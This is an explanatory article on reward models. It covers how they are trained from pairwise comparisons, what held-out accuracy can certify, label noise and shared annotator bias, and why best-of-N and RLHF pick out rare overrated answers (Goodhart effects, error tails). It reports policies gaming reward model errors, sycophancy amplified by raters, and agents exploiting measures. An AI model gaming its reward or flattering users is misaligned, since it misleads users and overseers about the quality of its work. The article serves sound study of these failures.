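# Average-case accuracy and worst-case optimization: what can be certified about a reward model

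## What is a reward model, and how is it tested and used?

A reward model is a learned function that scores an answer, usually a language model's reply to a prompt. The score is meant to track how good people would judge the answer to be. Developers want such a function because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful reply or a good summary, and paying people to read every reply produced during training would be slow and very expensive. So they collect human judgements on a sample of replies, fit a function to those judgements, and then use the function in place of the people. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda written mostly at the AI company DeepMind, describes this as splitting the problem into first learning what to achieve and then learning how to achieve it.

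The best-known version of the procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025, revised through September 2026) treats RLHF as one of several stages in building a modern language model. Another stage trains the model on problems whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems. Developers still need reward models for qualities that no program can check, such as tone, clarity and whether a reply gives the user what they wanted.

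### From comparisons to scores

A reward model is trained on many comparisons, in each of which a person sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, gives an example from a public dataset called PRISM. The prompt was a question about who the South African president is. One language model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The annotator preferred the second answer.

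Annotators often record how strongly they prefer an answer, on a five- or eight-point scale, but Lambert reports that developers mostly discard the strength and train only on which answer was chosen. He also points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than the other one, and sometimes both are wrong.

People often disagree about these choices. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, released 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They gave their labelers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and answered questions in a shared chat room. Even so, on a subset of the comparisons, the labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. A reward model that matched every such label would therefore reproduce a good deal of noise.

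To get from choices to numbers, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88%, three points 95%.

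Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible. For each pair, the training procedure computes a penalty:

log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

The penalty is 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by two points, 0.69 when the two tie, and 2.13 when the chosen answer trails by two. Training lowers the average penalty over all pairs, which raises the scores of chosen answers and lowers those of rejected ones. The reward model is usually a language model whose final layer, which predicts the next word, has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. Liu and colleagues note that, with the rest of the network fixed, training this new layer is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features.

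Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding five points to every score changes nothing, and the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. Nobody observes a true score, only choices, so it isn't obvious that one exists for the reward model to get right or wrong. Sriraman and Block (2026) raise this doubt in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* and call expected reward "a somewhat artificial construct". Most of the theory still assumes a true reward, meaning the quality the reward model is supposed to measure. Experimenters often use a stronger "gold" reward model or an exact checker in its place.

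### The usual test

Developers set aside some of the comparison pairs before fitting the reward model. After fitting, they measure the share of these pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the answer labelled as better. This share is called the held-out accuracy, and random guessing would get 50% on average.

A policy is the model that produces answers, treated as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. The base policy is that model before anyone optimizes it against the reward model. To measure accuracy formally, Sriraman and Block draw two answers independently from the base policy and measure how often the reward model and the true reward disagree about which is better. If only one of them rates the two answers equally, that counts as half a disagreement. They describe answers drawn this way as "typical". The measure ignores the size of a mistake, so a slightly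 overrated answer and an enormously overrated one count the same if they cause the same disagreements. It also weights each answer by how often the base policy produces it, so a very rare answer has little effect on the result.

A reward model benchmark is a fixed, usually public set of such test items, used to compare reward models. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2* from 1,865 prompts in six domains: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. Each prompt outside the last domain has one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. They tried to base correctness on more than taste. A short program checks whether an answer follows an instruction such as avoiding the letter u. For mathematics, they took a majority vote among sampled solutions and then verified every item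 by hand.

The best reward model in a 2025 benchmark comparison averaged 84.1%, but scored only 66.3% on precise instructions. The comparison also included general language models prompted to act as judges, a common substitute for a purpose-built reward model. The best of these, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 79.5%. Twenty language models, with some help from human writers, wrote the answers being scored. A benchmark score therefore measures accuracy on that particular mixture of answers, which may be quite unlike what a given developer's policy produces.

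### Two ways to optimize against the score

The simpler use is best-of-N, which draws N answers from the base policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, without changing the language model. Lambert says that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query, often rely on related techniques. Best-of-N can compete with more elaborate training. In a post on Goodhart's law (the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target), OpenAI reports that best-of-64 outperformed reinforcement learning on WebGPT, its model that answers questions by browsing the web. Part of the reason may be that 64 attempts could visit many more websites than one.

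How much optimization is that? The standard yardstick is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimized policy has moved from the base policy. For each answer, take the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the optimized policy and its probability under the base policy, then average over the optimized policy's own answers. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and zero means that nothing has moved. OpenAI offers a handy way to picture it: if one keeps sampling until an answer falls in some chosen set, the KL divergence is minus the logarithm of the chance that a single draw lands there. For best-of-N there is a formula:

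KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

This gives 1.40 nats for N = 10, 3.62 for N = 100 and 5.91 for N = 1,000. In the picture above, best-of-1,000 moves as far from the base policy as restricting outputs to a set that the base policy hits about once in 370 tries. Each tenfold increase in N adds only a little over two nats, so best-of-N needs a great many samples to move far.

The formula is exact when no two draws can tie, but for years researchers quoted it as exact in every case. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is in general only an upper bound. Their counterexample has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. At most, the optimized policy always gives the better answer, so its KL divergence from the original policy never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases.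 Drawing the same answer twice counts as a tie, so the formula is nearly exact when repeats are unlikely, as they are when N is modest and the answers are long and each very improbable.

The other use is reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. The model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Stiennon and colleagues laid out the pipeline in three steps that one can repeat: collect comparisons, fit a reward model, optimize a policy against it. The quantity to maximize is not the score alone but

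average score − β × KL

where β sets the price of moving away from the base policy. They gave two reasons for the penalty. It stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those in the reward model's training data. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still use a penalty of this kind as of 2026.

The policy that maximizes this objective multiplies each answer's base probability by exp(score/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Every extra β points of score multiply an answer's relative odds by about 2.7, so even a very rare answer can become common if its score is high enough. Actual training only approximates this policy, but it can move far from the base model. In tasks such as summarization, OpenAI typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Best-of-N would need roughly 60,000 draws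 per prompt to reach the same distance. OpenAI also found that, at small distances, best-of-N produced more improvement per nat than reinforcement learning did.

### Three kinds of error

Suppose a prompt has only five possible answers. The numbers below are invented, and "error" means the gap between the score and the true reward. The last column follows from the exact best-of-N probabilities that Beirami and colleagues derive.

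| Answer | Base policy's probability | True reward | Reward model's score | Error | Probability under best-of-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 3 | 3.2 | 0.2 | almost 0 |
| B | 30% | 5 | 4.9 | 0.1 | almost 0 |
| C | 20% | 6 | 6.3 | 0.3 | 0.003% |
| D | 9% | 8 | 7.8 | 0.2 | 36.6% |
| E | 1% | 1 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 63.4% |

This reward model is 97% accurate on an ordinary test using pairs of different answers from the base policy. It ranks A to D correctly and makes mistakes only on pairs that include E.

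The average-case error is the expected error on answers drawn from a fixed test distribution. It is 0.27 when that distribution is the base policy. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) squares each error before averaging, which gives large errors more weight. The average squared error here is 0.68, and nearly all of it comes from E.

The error on selected outputs is the expected error on the answers that the optimized policy produces. Under best-of-100 it is 5.1, about nineteen times the average-case error, even though the reward model gives each answer the same score as before. The error depends on the policy as well as the reward model, and under best-of-10 it is only 0.98. True reward averages 4.6 under the base policy, rises to 6.6 under best-of-10, then drops to 3.6 under best-of-100, while the average score rises from 4.8 under the base policy to 8.6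 under best-of-100. Researchers use the term "overoptimization" for the stage where the score keeps rising but true reward stalls or falls.

The worst-case error is the largest error on any possible answer, which is 8.0 here. It doesn't depend on the policy, so a bound on it would cover every policy. With only five answers, we can read it off the table, but a real prompt has far more possible answers than anyone could list, let alone judge.

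### What it means to certify

In 2018, Leike and colleagues wanted "safety certificates", meaning evidence that could convince a third party to trust a system. This could be anything from a score on a secret test suite to a machine-checkable proof. A stricter definition is more useful for telling the three errors apart, where a certificate is a statement that a specified quantity stays within a specified bound, with its confidence level and conditions.

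A certificate for the reward model in the table might state that, with 95% confidence, the average-case error on answers from this base policy is at most 0.5, provided that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. That statement could be sound and a developer who runs best-of-100 could still get an error of 5.1, because the certificate bounds a different quantity. A test score alone isn't a certificate, because a certificate must also specify what is bounded, with what confidence, and for which prompts and policies. Leike and colleagues listed theoretical guarantees as the most ambitious route to trust, and wrote that for the popular deep networks and training methods there was "a dire lack of any such guarantees".

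## What does accuracy on held-out pairs guarantee?

A held-out accuracy can support a certificate about one quantity: the chance that the reward model and the label agree on a fresh pair from the same source. Call this the true agreement. The measured accuracy estimates it from n pairs, and Hoeffding's inequality, a 1963 result about averages of independent, bounded quantities, limits how far off the estimate is likely to be:

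P(measured and true agreement differ by t or more) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for t gives a margin of about 1.36/√n. For 2,000 pairs, that is about 3 percentage points either way. If a reward model agrees with 78% of 2,000 labels, its developer can say with 95% confidence that the true agreement lies between 75% and 81%. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs, and a margin of one point takes about 18,400.

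The inequality holds for any reward model, whatever its size, and for any number of possible answers. But it requires independent pairs, which benchmarks don't always supply. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models prefer correct answers to incorrect ones. For each subject, it uses five pairs from each of up to 512 sets of answers, where each set contains one language model's attempts at one prompt. Treating these as 2,560 independent pairs gives a margin of 2.7 points. But a reward model that misjudges one pair from a set will probably misjudge others from it, and a cautious calculation that counts each set as one observation gives a margin of 6 points.

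The inequality also requires that nobody chose the reward model by its results on the same pairs. Malik and colleagues evaluated more than 100 reward models, and the highest score among that many is probably due partly to luck. With 2,000 pairs, a guarantee that covers 100 models at once has a margin of 4.6 percentage points instead of 3. Bounds for a reward model evaluated on its own training data need further assumptions.

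When errors are very rare, the rule of three is simpler than Hoeffding's inequality and gives a tighter bound. It states that if a reward model makes no errors on n pairs, its error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because a model with an error rate of 3/n would judge n independent pairs without error only about 5% of the time. So 2,000 pairs with no errors show only that the error rate is below about 0.15% at that confidence. Certifying an error rate below one in a million takes about three million pairs with no errors, or about 4.7 million with one error.

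Careful human judgement at that scale is impractical. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional work, experts needed over an hour on average for each comparison. At an hour each, three million comparisons would take one person about 1,500 years of full-time work. Quicker judgements would greatly reduce that time, but a single wrong label is enough to introduce an error into a run that would otherwise have none.

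### What the number leaves open

Accuracy doesn't measure the size of a mistake, so a mistake can grow without changing the accuracy. In the five-answer example above, raising the bad answer E's score from 9 to 12 would leave held-out accuracy at 97%. Best-of-N wouldn't change either, since it uses only the ranking. But under the objective with a KL penalty, at β = 1, the same increase would raise the optimal policy's probability of producing E from 18% to 81%. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, make the general point that two reward models can rank every pair identically and still lead to different policies.

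Average accuracy can also hide where the mistakes are. The reward model that topped RewardBench 2 scored 98.4% on staying on topic but was weak on precise instructions. (Only 160 prompts tested precise instructions, so its score there has a margin of error of about 11 points either way.) Developers can break accuracy down only by categories that they thought to record. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) usefully separates the pairs where people preferred the longer answer from those where they preferred the shorter one. Suppose a reward model biased toward longer answers gets 95% of the first group right and 45% of the second. If people preferred the longer answer in 70% of pairs, the model's overall accuracy is still 80%.

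Each held-out pair contains two answers to the same prompt, so accuracy doesn't test how scores compare across prompts. For example, adding ten points to the score of every answer to a cooking prompt would leave accuracy unchanged. This is harmless when the reward model only has to choose among answers to the same prompt, but it matters if a product blocks every answer below a fixed score. Even for a single prompt, a test that pairs short answers only with short ones and long answers only with long ones gives no evidence of whether the reward model overrates long answers as a group.

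Finally, the guarantee covers only the distribution that supplied the pairs. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) define accuracy relative to a test distribution, so a reward model has a separate accuracy for each one. To show how much the match between training and test data matters, they trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on pairs from one of the four, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback reached 82.2%. The other three reached between 74.0% and 78.4%, and the two lowest-scoring models were trained on datasets that focus on safety.

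The same reward model can also score very differently on two benchmarks. Malik and colleagues report that leading models score 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2 than on its predecessor, RewardBench. Part of the drop comes from having four answers to choose from instead of two. But RewardBench also contained formatting cues that gave away the preferred answer. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the preferred answer put its result in a box, while the rejected one put it after the heading "# Answer". A reward model could do well on these pairs by recognizing the layout.

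Lamparth and colleagues prove that even a richer test on the same distribution can fail to show whether an edit to a reward model worked. They consider a developer who edits the model to remove a known bias, such as a preference for longer answers. The edit may succeed, it may shift the optimized policy onto another bias, or it may go too far and lower the true reward. All three outcomes can produce identical results under every score computed on the test distribution, even if the tester knows the true reward. In their demonstration, a length penalty shortened a small language model's answers, as intended, but the model also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. The same training without the penalty left its confidence and accuracy where they had started. Testing on answers from the optimized policies, while tracking the other biases, can separate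 the three outcomes.

### Wrong labels

The guarantee concerns agreement with labels, and some labels are wrong. Suppose that each label is wrong at random with probability η, whatever the pair. A reward model with true accuracy a matches a label when both are right or both are wrong, so

expected agreement = a(1 − η) + (1 − a)η

With a = 0.9 and η = 0.25, this is 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70. A perfect reward model would show only 0.75. To recover the true accuracy, turn the formula round:

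a = (agreement − η) / (1 − 2η)

At η = 0.25 the denominator is one half, so each point of agreement corresponds to two points of accuracy, and the 3-point margin from 2,000 pairs becomes 6 points. The accuracy estimate also depends heavily on η, which nobody knows exactly. An agreement of 70% implies an accuracy of 83% if η is 0.20, and 100% if η is 0.30.

Recent studies of human agreement suggest that label noise on this scale is common. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Agreement between different people was no lower than the overall 68% in two other studies, at 71% among experts in *GDPval* and close to 80% among three doctoral students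 who judged 300 pairs in *TaP* (2025). *TaP* gives the usual range as 60–75%.

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of research reports and found that two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. They call this rate a practical upper bound on what any reward model could score, and conclude that their own model, at 65.7%, has closed most of the gap.

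Whether that is right depends on why the experts disagree. Suppose each expert errs independently on 17% of pairs. Two experts then agree 71.4% of the time, but a majority vote of three, which is how Lv and colleagues set their labels, is right 92% of the time. A perfect reward model would score 92%, and theirs would fall well short of that. Now suppose the experts always agree on 43% of pairs and effectively toss a coin on the other 57%. Two experts again agree 71.4% of the time, but no reward model can score higher than that on average. Three votes per pair can't distinguish these cases, because both produce the same share of unanimous verdicts.

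*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates disagreement that comes from slips and unclear instructions, which better procedures can reduce, from disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experiences. When people disagree about a pair because of their beliefs and experiences, there may be no single right label, and then it makes little sense to speak of an error rate.

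A single η is a simplification. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, argue that labels are wrong more often on complex or ambiguous prompts. They ran a program to flag suspicious labels in several public datasets, and it flagged 3.6% of the labels in HelpSteer, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, a dataset built from online forums. The last figure can't be an ordinary rate of random error, because labels that are wrong 48% of the time are almost useless, and the reward model that Pukdee and colleagues trained on SHP reached 78.4% accuracy on a different dataset. The flagged shares are probably better evidence of how much datasets differ than of the value of η in any of them.

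Developers can get cleaner labels by discarding contested ones. Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgements per pair, kept the three that agreed best, and dropped the pair if even those differed widely. The remaining judgements agree very closely (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). But this filtering narrows the distribution again, so the accuracy applies only to pairs people can agree on, and the optimized policy may well produce answers they would disagree about.

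### Biases that training and test share

Random errors pull every reward model's score towards 50%, but as long as η is below one half, the better model still scores higher on average. Bias that the annotators share can reverse the order. Suppose that in 10% of pairs the worse answer flatters the user, and every annotator prefers it, in both the training and test data. A reward model that has learned to reward flattery but judges the other pairs correctly matches every label, although its true accuracy is 90%. A model that judges every pair correctly matches only 90% of the labels, so the developer would choose the wrong model, and a larger test with the same bias would make them more confident in that choice.

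More training data does not remove the bias either. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) finds that even with unlimited data, an idealized reward model learns to favour agreement if raters favour answers that affirm a user's stance. Checking annotators against one another may not help, because people who label under the same conditions may share the same distortions and so agree on wrong labels, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues.

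Language models used as annotators raise the same problem. In *TaP* they agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, well above the human rate. Their agreement could come from careful judgement or from shared habits, and we can't tell which from the agreement rate alone. The difference mattered in RewardBench, where, according to Wang and colleagues, GPT-4 decided some of the correct answers, and this favoured reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences.

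OpenAI had a related problem with an update that made GPT-4o too agreeable. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, and later wrote that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. Before the launch, offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Those trial users may well have shared the tastes of the users whose ratings shaped the reward.

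Detecting a shared bias requires labels from another source. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses grade-school mathematics questions, where a correct answer stays correct at any length. Its test set includes correct answers padded to an average of 477 words, which can show whether length alone leads a reward model to prefer a wrong answer. This method works when someone already suspects the bias and correctness is easy to establish, which it isn't for tone or tact.

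### What the test is good for

Held-out accuracy is still a sensible first test, because once the labels exist, a developer only has to run the reward model on stored answers. Frick and colleagues call the alternative, training a language model against each candidate and evaluating the result, "prohibitively expensive". They did this for only nine reward models, and then needed 12,190 human votes to rank the results. Accuracy is also an unbiased estimate for the distribution the test pairs come from, meaning that its average over many repeated tests would approach the true rate of agreement. Whether it predicts the results of training is a separate, empirical question.

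Testing on held-out pairs is most useful for rejecting bad reward models. Frick and colleagues included a crude rule that prefers the longer answer. On pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer, it averaged 46%, which is worse than guessing, and its accuracy on programming problems was 31%. The best reward model averaged 69%. Lv and colleagues found that a general checklist, written by people and applied to every research report, matched the experts' choices 48.8% of the time. With roughly 565 test pairs, the margin of error is about 6 points, so they could see that the checklist was indistinguishable from guessing before training anything against it.

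## Why would optimization pick out a reward model's rare errors?

Held-out accuracy describes how a reward model does on typical answers, whereas best-of-N and reinforcement learning both favour the answers with the highest scores. A reward model could therefore pass the test and still be a bad target. The argument goes like this:

1. The reward model overrates some answers, so that they score higher than better ones.
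2. These answers are rare in the distribution that supplied the test pairs.
3. The optimizer makes high-scoring answers more likely.
4. The optimizer can reach the overrated answers.
5. Therefore, the optimized policy produces overrated answers far more often than they occurred in the test.

Suppose that, for every prompt, one in 1,000 of the base policy's answers is worthless but gets the top score, and that the reward model ranks all the other answers correctly. A random pair reveals the error only if exactly one of its two answers is worthless. That happens in about 0.2% of pairs, so the reward model's accuracy is about 99.8%. Best-of-N, however, returns a worthless answer whenever its N draws include at least one, and the probability of that is

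1 − 0.999^N

This is 0.1% at N = 1, 9.5% at N = 100 and 63% at N = 1,000.

If worthless answers were a hundred times rarer, at one in 100,000, a test of 2,000 pairs (4,000 answers) would have a 96% chance of containing none, in which case the reward model would get a perfect score. At one in 1,000, the same test would contain about four, but evaluators could easily attribute so few errors to noisy labels. With the rarer errors, best-of-N would need a hundred times as many draws to fail as often as before.

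Suppose each ordinary answer's true reward is its quality percentile among ordinary answers, from 0 to 100, and a worthless answer's true reward is 0.

| N | Worthless answers returned (one in 1,000) | Average true reward (one in 1,000) | Worthless answers returned (one in 100,000) | Average true reward (one in 100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50 | 0.001% | 50 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 90 | 0.01% | 91 |
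| 100 | 9.5% | 90 | 0.1% | 99 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 37 | 1.0% | 99 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | almost 0 | 9.5% | 90 |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | almost 0 | 63% | 37 |

With one worthless answer in 1,000, true reward peaks at 94 when N is about 31. Beyond about N = 690, a developer would do better to pick a single answer at random. The average score keeps rising as N increases.

### Are the premises true?

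Every reward model makes mistakes, but the argument needs overrated answers that come near the top of the ranking. If a reward model underrates a rare excellent answer, best-of-N misses it and returns the next best. If it scores a terrible answer as mediocre, best-of-N will hardly ever return that answer when N is large. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express this with a formula. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of answers at score percentile u, where u runs from 0 to 1. Then

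average true reward under best-of-N = ∫ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du

Best-of-N gives percentile u of the reward model's scores a weight of N · u^(N−1), which concentrates near u = 1 as N grows. If Q(u) is the average true reward at percentile u, then true reward can fall as N increases only if Q falls somewhere. In the worked example, Q climbs steadily until the 99.9th percentile and then drops to zero.

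*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a real example of an overrated answer. The prompt was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? Best-of-10 against a small reward model returned "A sponge". Best-of-100 returned an answer about a tornado. The small reward model scored the tornado answer much higher than the sponge answer (0.90 against 0.23), but the larger "gold" model scored it much lower (−0.34 against 0.48).

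It is unclear whether such answers are common enough to matter. Gui and colleagues found few declines in true reward on real sets of answers, all of them in code generation. But most of these sets had only 32 answers per prompt, and an answer that the base policy gives once in 1,000 draws would be missing from 97% of such sets. Gui and colleagues also warn against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of answers in the set.

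It is plausible that overrated answers are rare in the test, partly because common ones would lower accuracy and the developer would probably reject the reward model. To look for rare ones, developers could run best-of-1,000 on 50 prompts and have people judge only the 50 winners, instead of labelling random pairs. In the one-in-1,000 example, about 32 of the winners would be worthless, so the problem would be obvious. This takes 50,000 generated answers but only 50 human judgements. It wouldn't help much if only one in 100,000 answers were overrated, because the most likely result would be no worthless winners.

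Best-of-N favours high scores by definition. At N = 64, the winner comes from the top 1% of answers almost half the time. Kwa and Thomas (2023), in the forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, point out that reinforcement learning isn't the same as picking a model's highest-scoring answers, because the training algorithm has its own biases about what the model learns. These biases could steer a policy towards or away from overrated answers. But Gao and colleagues found that the relationship between the reward model's score and the gold score was similar for reinforcement learning and best-of-N. So it seems unwise to count on the training algorithm to avoid a reward model's errors without a specific reason to expect this.

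Whether the optimizer can reach the overrated answers depends on how hard it optimizes. Gui and colleagues prove that if two reward models differ only in how good their top-scoring answers are, and these make up a share δ of all answers, then the average true reward under best-of-N differs by at most

(range of true reward) × N × δ

At N = 100, errors that affect one answer in 100,000 can therefore cause a loss of at most 0.1% of the range. Roughly speaking, errors much rarer than one in N have little effect on best-of-N.

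Reinforcement learning can go further because each update starts from a policy that earlier updates have changed. If the overrated answers share a feature that comes in degrees, such as flattery, then mildly flattering answers may score a little higher than plain ones, and training can move towards extreme flattery in small steps. An overrated answer is harder to reach if no similar answers score well, because the policy has to produce it by chance before training can reinforce it. Even so, if one in 100,000 of the base policy's answers is of this kind, a million draws would include about ten.

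Rarity also gives little protection once optimization with a KL penalty has run to completion. Under the exp(score/β) weighting described earlier, if all other answers have the same score, a one-in-1,000 answer reaches 50% probability once its score leads by 6.9β, and a one-in-100,000 answer does so with a lead of 11.5β. A lead 67% larger therefore makes up for an answer being a hundred times rarer.

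The conclusion is only about how often overrated answers appear. In the table, best-of-10 returns worthless answers ten times as often as the base policy, but average true reward rises from 50 to 90. To know whether optimization does more harm than good, we need to know more about the errors.

### Ordinary noise and unfamiliar answers

Selection makes scores misleading even if the reward model has no strange failures. Suppose each score is the true reward plus random noise that averages zero. The top answer probably scored highest partly because it is good and partly because its noise was positive, so its score will be too high on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that whenever people choose the option with the highest estimated value, it will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased.

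Their simplest example, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes, has three options that are all worth exactly zero, each estimated with noise of standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, all of it error. With 100 options the highest estimate averages 2.5, and with 1,000 it averages 3.2. The growth is slow because the expected maximum of N standard Gaussian draws never exceeds √(2 log N), as *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes.

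Selection can cause overestimation even when there is only one option, if that option is accepted only when its measured value passes a threshold. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change to an AI system that does harm of size e, measured with noise of standard deviation e. The measurement is right on average. But if a developer adopts the change only when it appears to help, then in the cases where it is adopted, the developer will have overestimated its effect by about 1.5e on average.

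Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this selection for noise "regressional Goodhart". It is the mildest of their four types of Goodhart effect, but they argue that no inexact measure can avoid it. Gao and colleagues worked out its size when the true reward and the error are independent and both Gaussian. On average, the true gain is a fixed share of the gain in score:

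share = variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of error)

Suppose the true reward and the error both have a standard deviation of 1, so that true reward's share of the score's variance is one half. Under best-of-100, the score rises by 3.5 on average and the true reward by 1.8, compared with 2.5 under a perfect reward model. Under best-of-1,000, the score rises by 4.6 and the true reward by 2.3, compared with 3.2 under a perfect model. The error reduces the gain, but more selection always increases true reward. This reward model is only 75% accurate on random pairs, yet at N = 1,000 it is a far better target than the 99.8% accurate one, which does worse than random choice at that N.

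Smith and Winkler propose correcting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which in this Gaussian example means halving each answer's lead over the average. That gives the developer an unbiased forecast. But every lead shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change and best-of-N returns the same answer. The correction changes the choice only if some answers have noisier scores than others and the developer knows which.

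The worthless answers in the worked example are a different problem, which Manheim and Garrabrant call "extremal Goodhart". Here, selection leads to unusual cases where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. They describe two ways that this can happen:

- The measure may be too simple. For example, a straight line can fit the data well over the range that someone observed and go badly wrong outside it.
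- The relationship itself may change. A wind gauge, for instance, may read too low once the wind exceeds what it was built to withstand.

Gao and colleagues suggest length as an example for reward models. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model might learn that longer is better without limit, and a policy trained on it would produce very long answers that nobody wants.

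A reward model can be very accurate on average and still be wrong about the option it ranks highest. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the options are numbers between 0 and 1 and the model's predictions lie on a straight line. The model's average squared error on randomly chosen options can be arbitrarily small, yet it predicts the best outcome for option 1, where the real outcome is zero. Testing on held-out data doesn't help, because the held-out options come from the same distribution as the rest.

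*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It suggests that Bayesian reasoning can handle regressional Goodhart, but that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because the behaviour changes sharply as optimization gets stronger.

Manheim and Garrabrant's other two types are causal and adversarial. In causal Goodhart, someone acts on the measure, or on something connected to it, in a way that breaks its link with the goal, like a teacher who raises students' grades without teaching them anything. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with its own aims exploits the measure. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the trends they measured might not hold for models that could.

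Gao and colleagues saw the gold score rise and then fall as optimization continued. Independent Gaussian noise can't produce a fall, so they attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. But they acknowledge that noise with a different distribution could also be responsible.

### Why the tails of the error matter

The relevant feature of the distribution is how quickly large values become rare in its upper tail. In a Gaussian distribution, which has a light tail, fewer than 1% of the values at least 4 standard deviations above average are at least 5 above. In a heavy-tailed distribution, large values become rare much more slowly. If the chance of exceeding x falls in proportion to 1/x³, for example, about half of the values above 4 are also above 5.

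Suppose again that the score is the true reward plus an independent error. If both parts are Gaussian, a very high score most likely comes from a fairly high true reward plus a fairly large error, because an extreme value of either one is extremely improbable. If the error has a heavy tail and the true reward doesn't, a very high score most likely comes from an enormous error on an ordinary answer.

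Kwa and Thomas turned this into two theorems about what happens to the average true reward as the score threshold rises.

- If the error has a heavy tail (technically, if it is "subexponential") and the tail of the true reward is lighter by more than a linear factor, then average true reward returns to what it was without any selection.
- If the error's tail is lighter than an exponential and true reward has no upper limit, then average true reward grows without limit.

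When the true reward and the error both have heavy tails, the result depends on which tail is heavier. If the true reward's tail is sufficiently heavier, nearly all of the selection is for true reward.

True reward often has a ceiling, as when an answer is either right or wrong. Gui and colleagues cover this case, again assuming that the error is independent:

| Tail of the error | Examples | Average true reward under ever stronger selection |
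|---|---|---|
| Lighter than exponential | Gaussian | Rises to the maximum |
| Exponential | Laplace | Levels off between the average and the maximum |
| Heavier than exponential | Power law, log-normal, Student's t | Returns to the average |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, obtained similar results by asking whether the measure and the goal stay correlated among the top candidates. With Gaussian error, the correlation approaches zero extremely slowly. With exponential error, it is exactly zero beyond some point, so further selection neither helps nor hurts. They call this a weak Goodhart's law. With power-law error and a bounded goal, the correlation becomes negative, which they call a strong Goodhart's law.

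The negative correlation arises because, under a power law, the larger an error has to be, the further it typically exceeds the required size. A poor candidate needs a larger error than a good one to pass a high threshold, so it tends to overshoot the threshold by more. Among the candidates above the threshold, the worst therefore tend to have the highest measured values.

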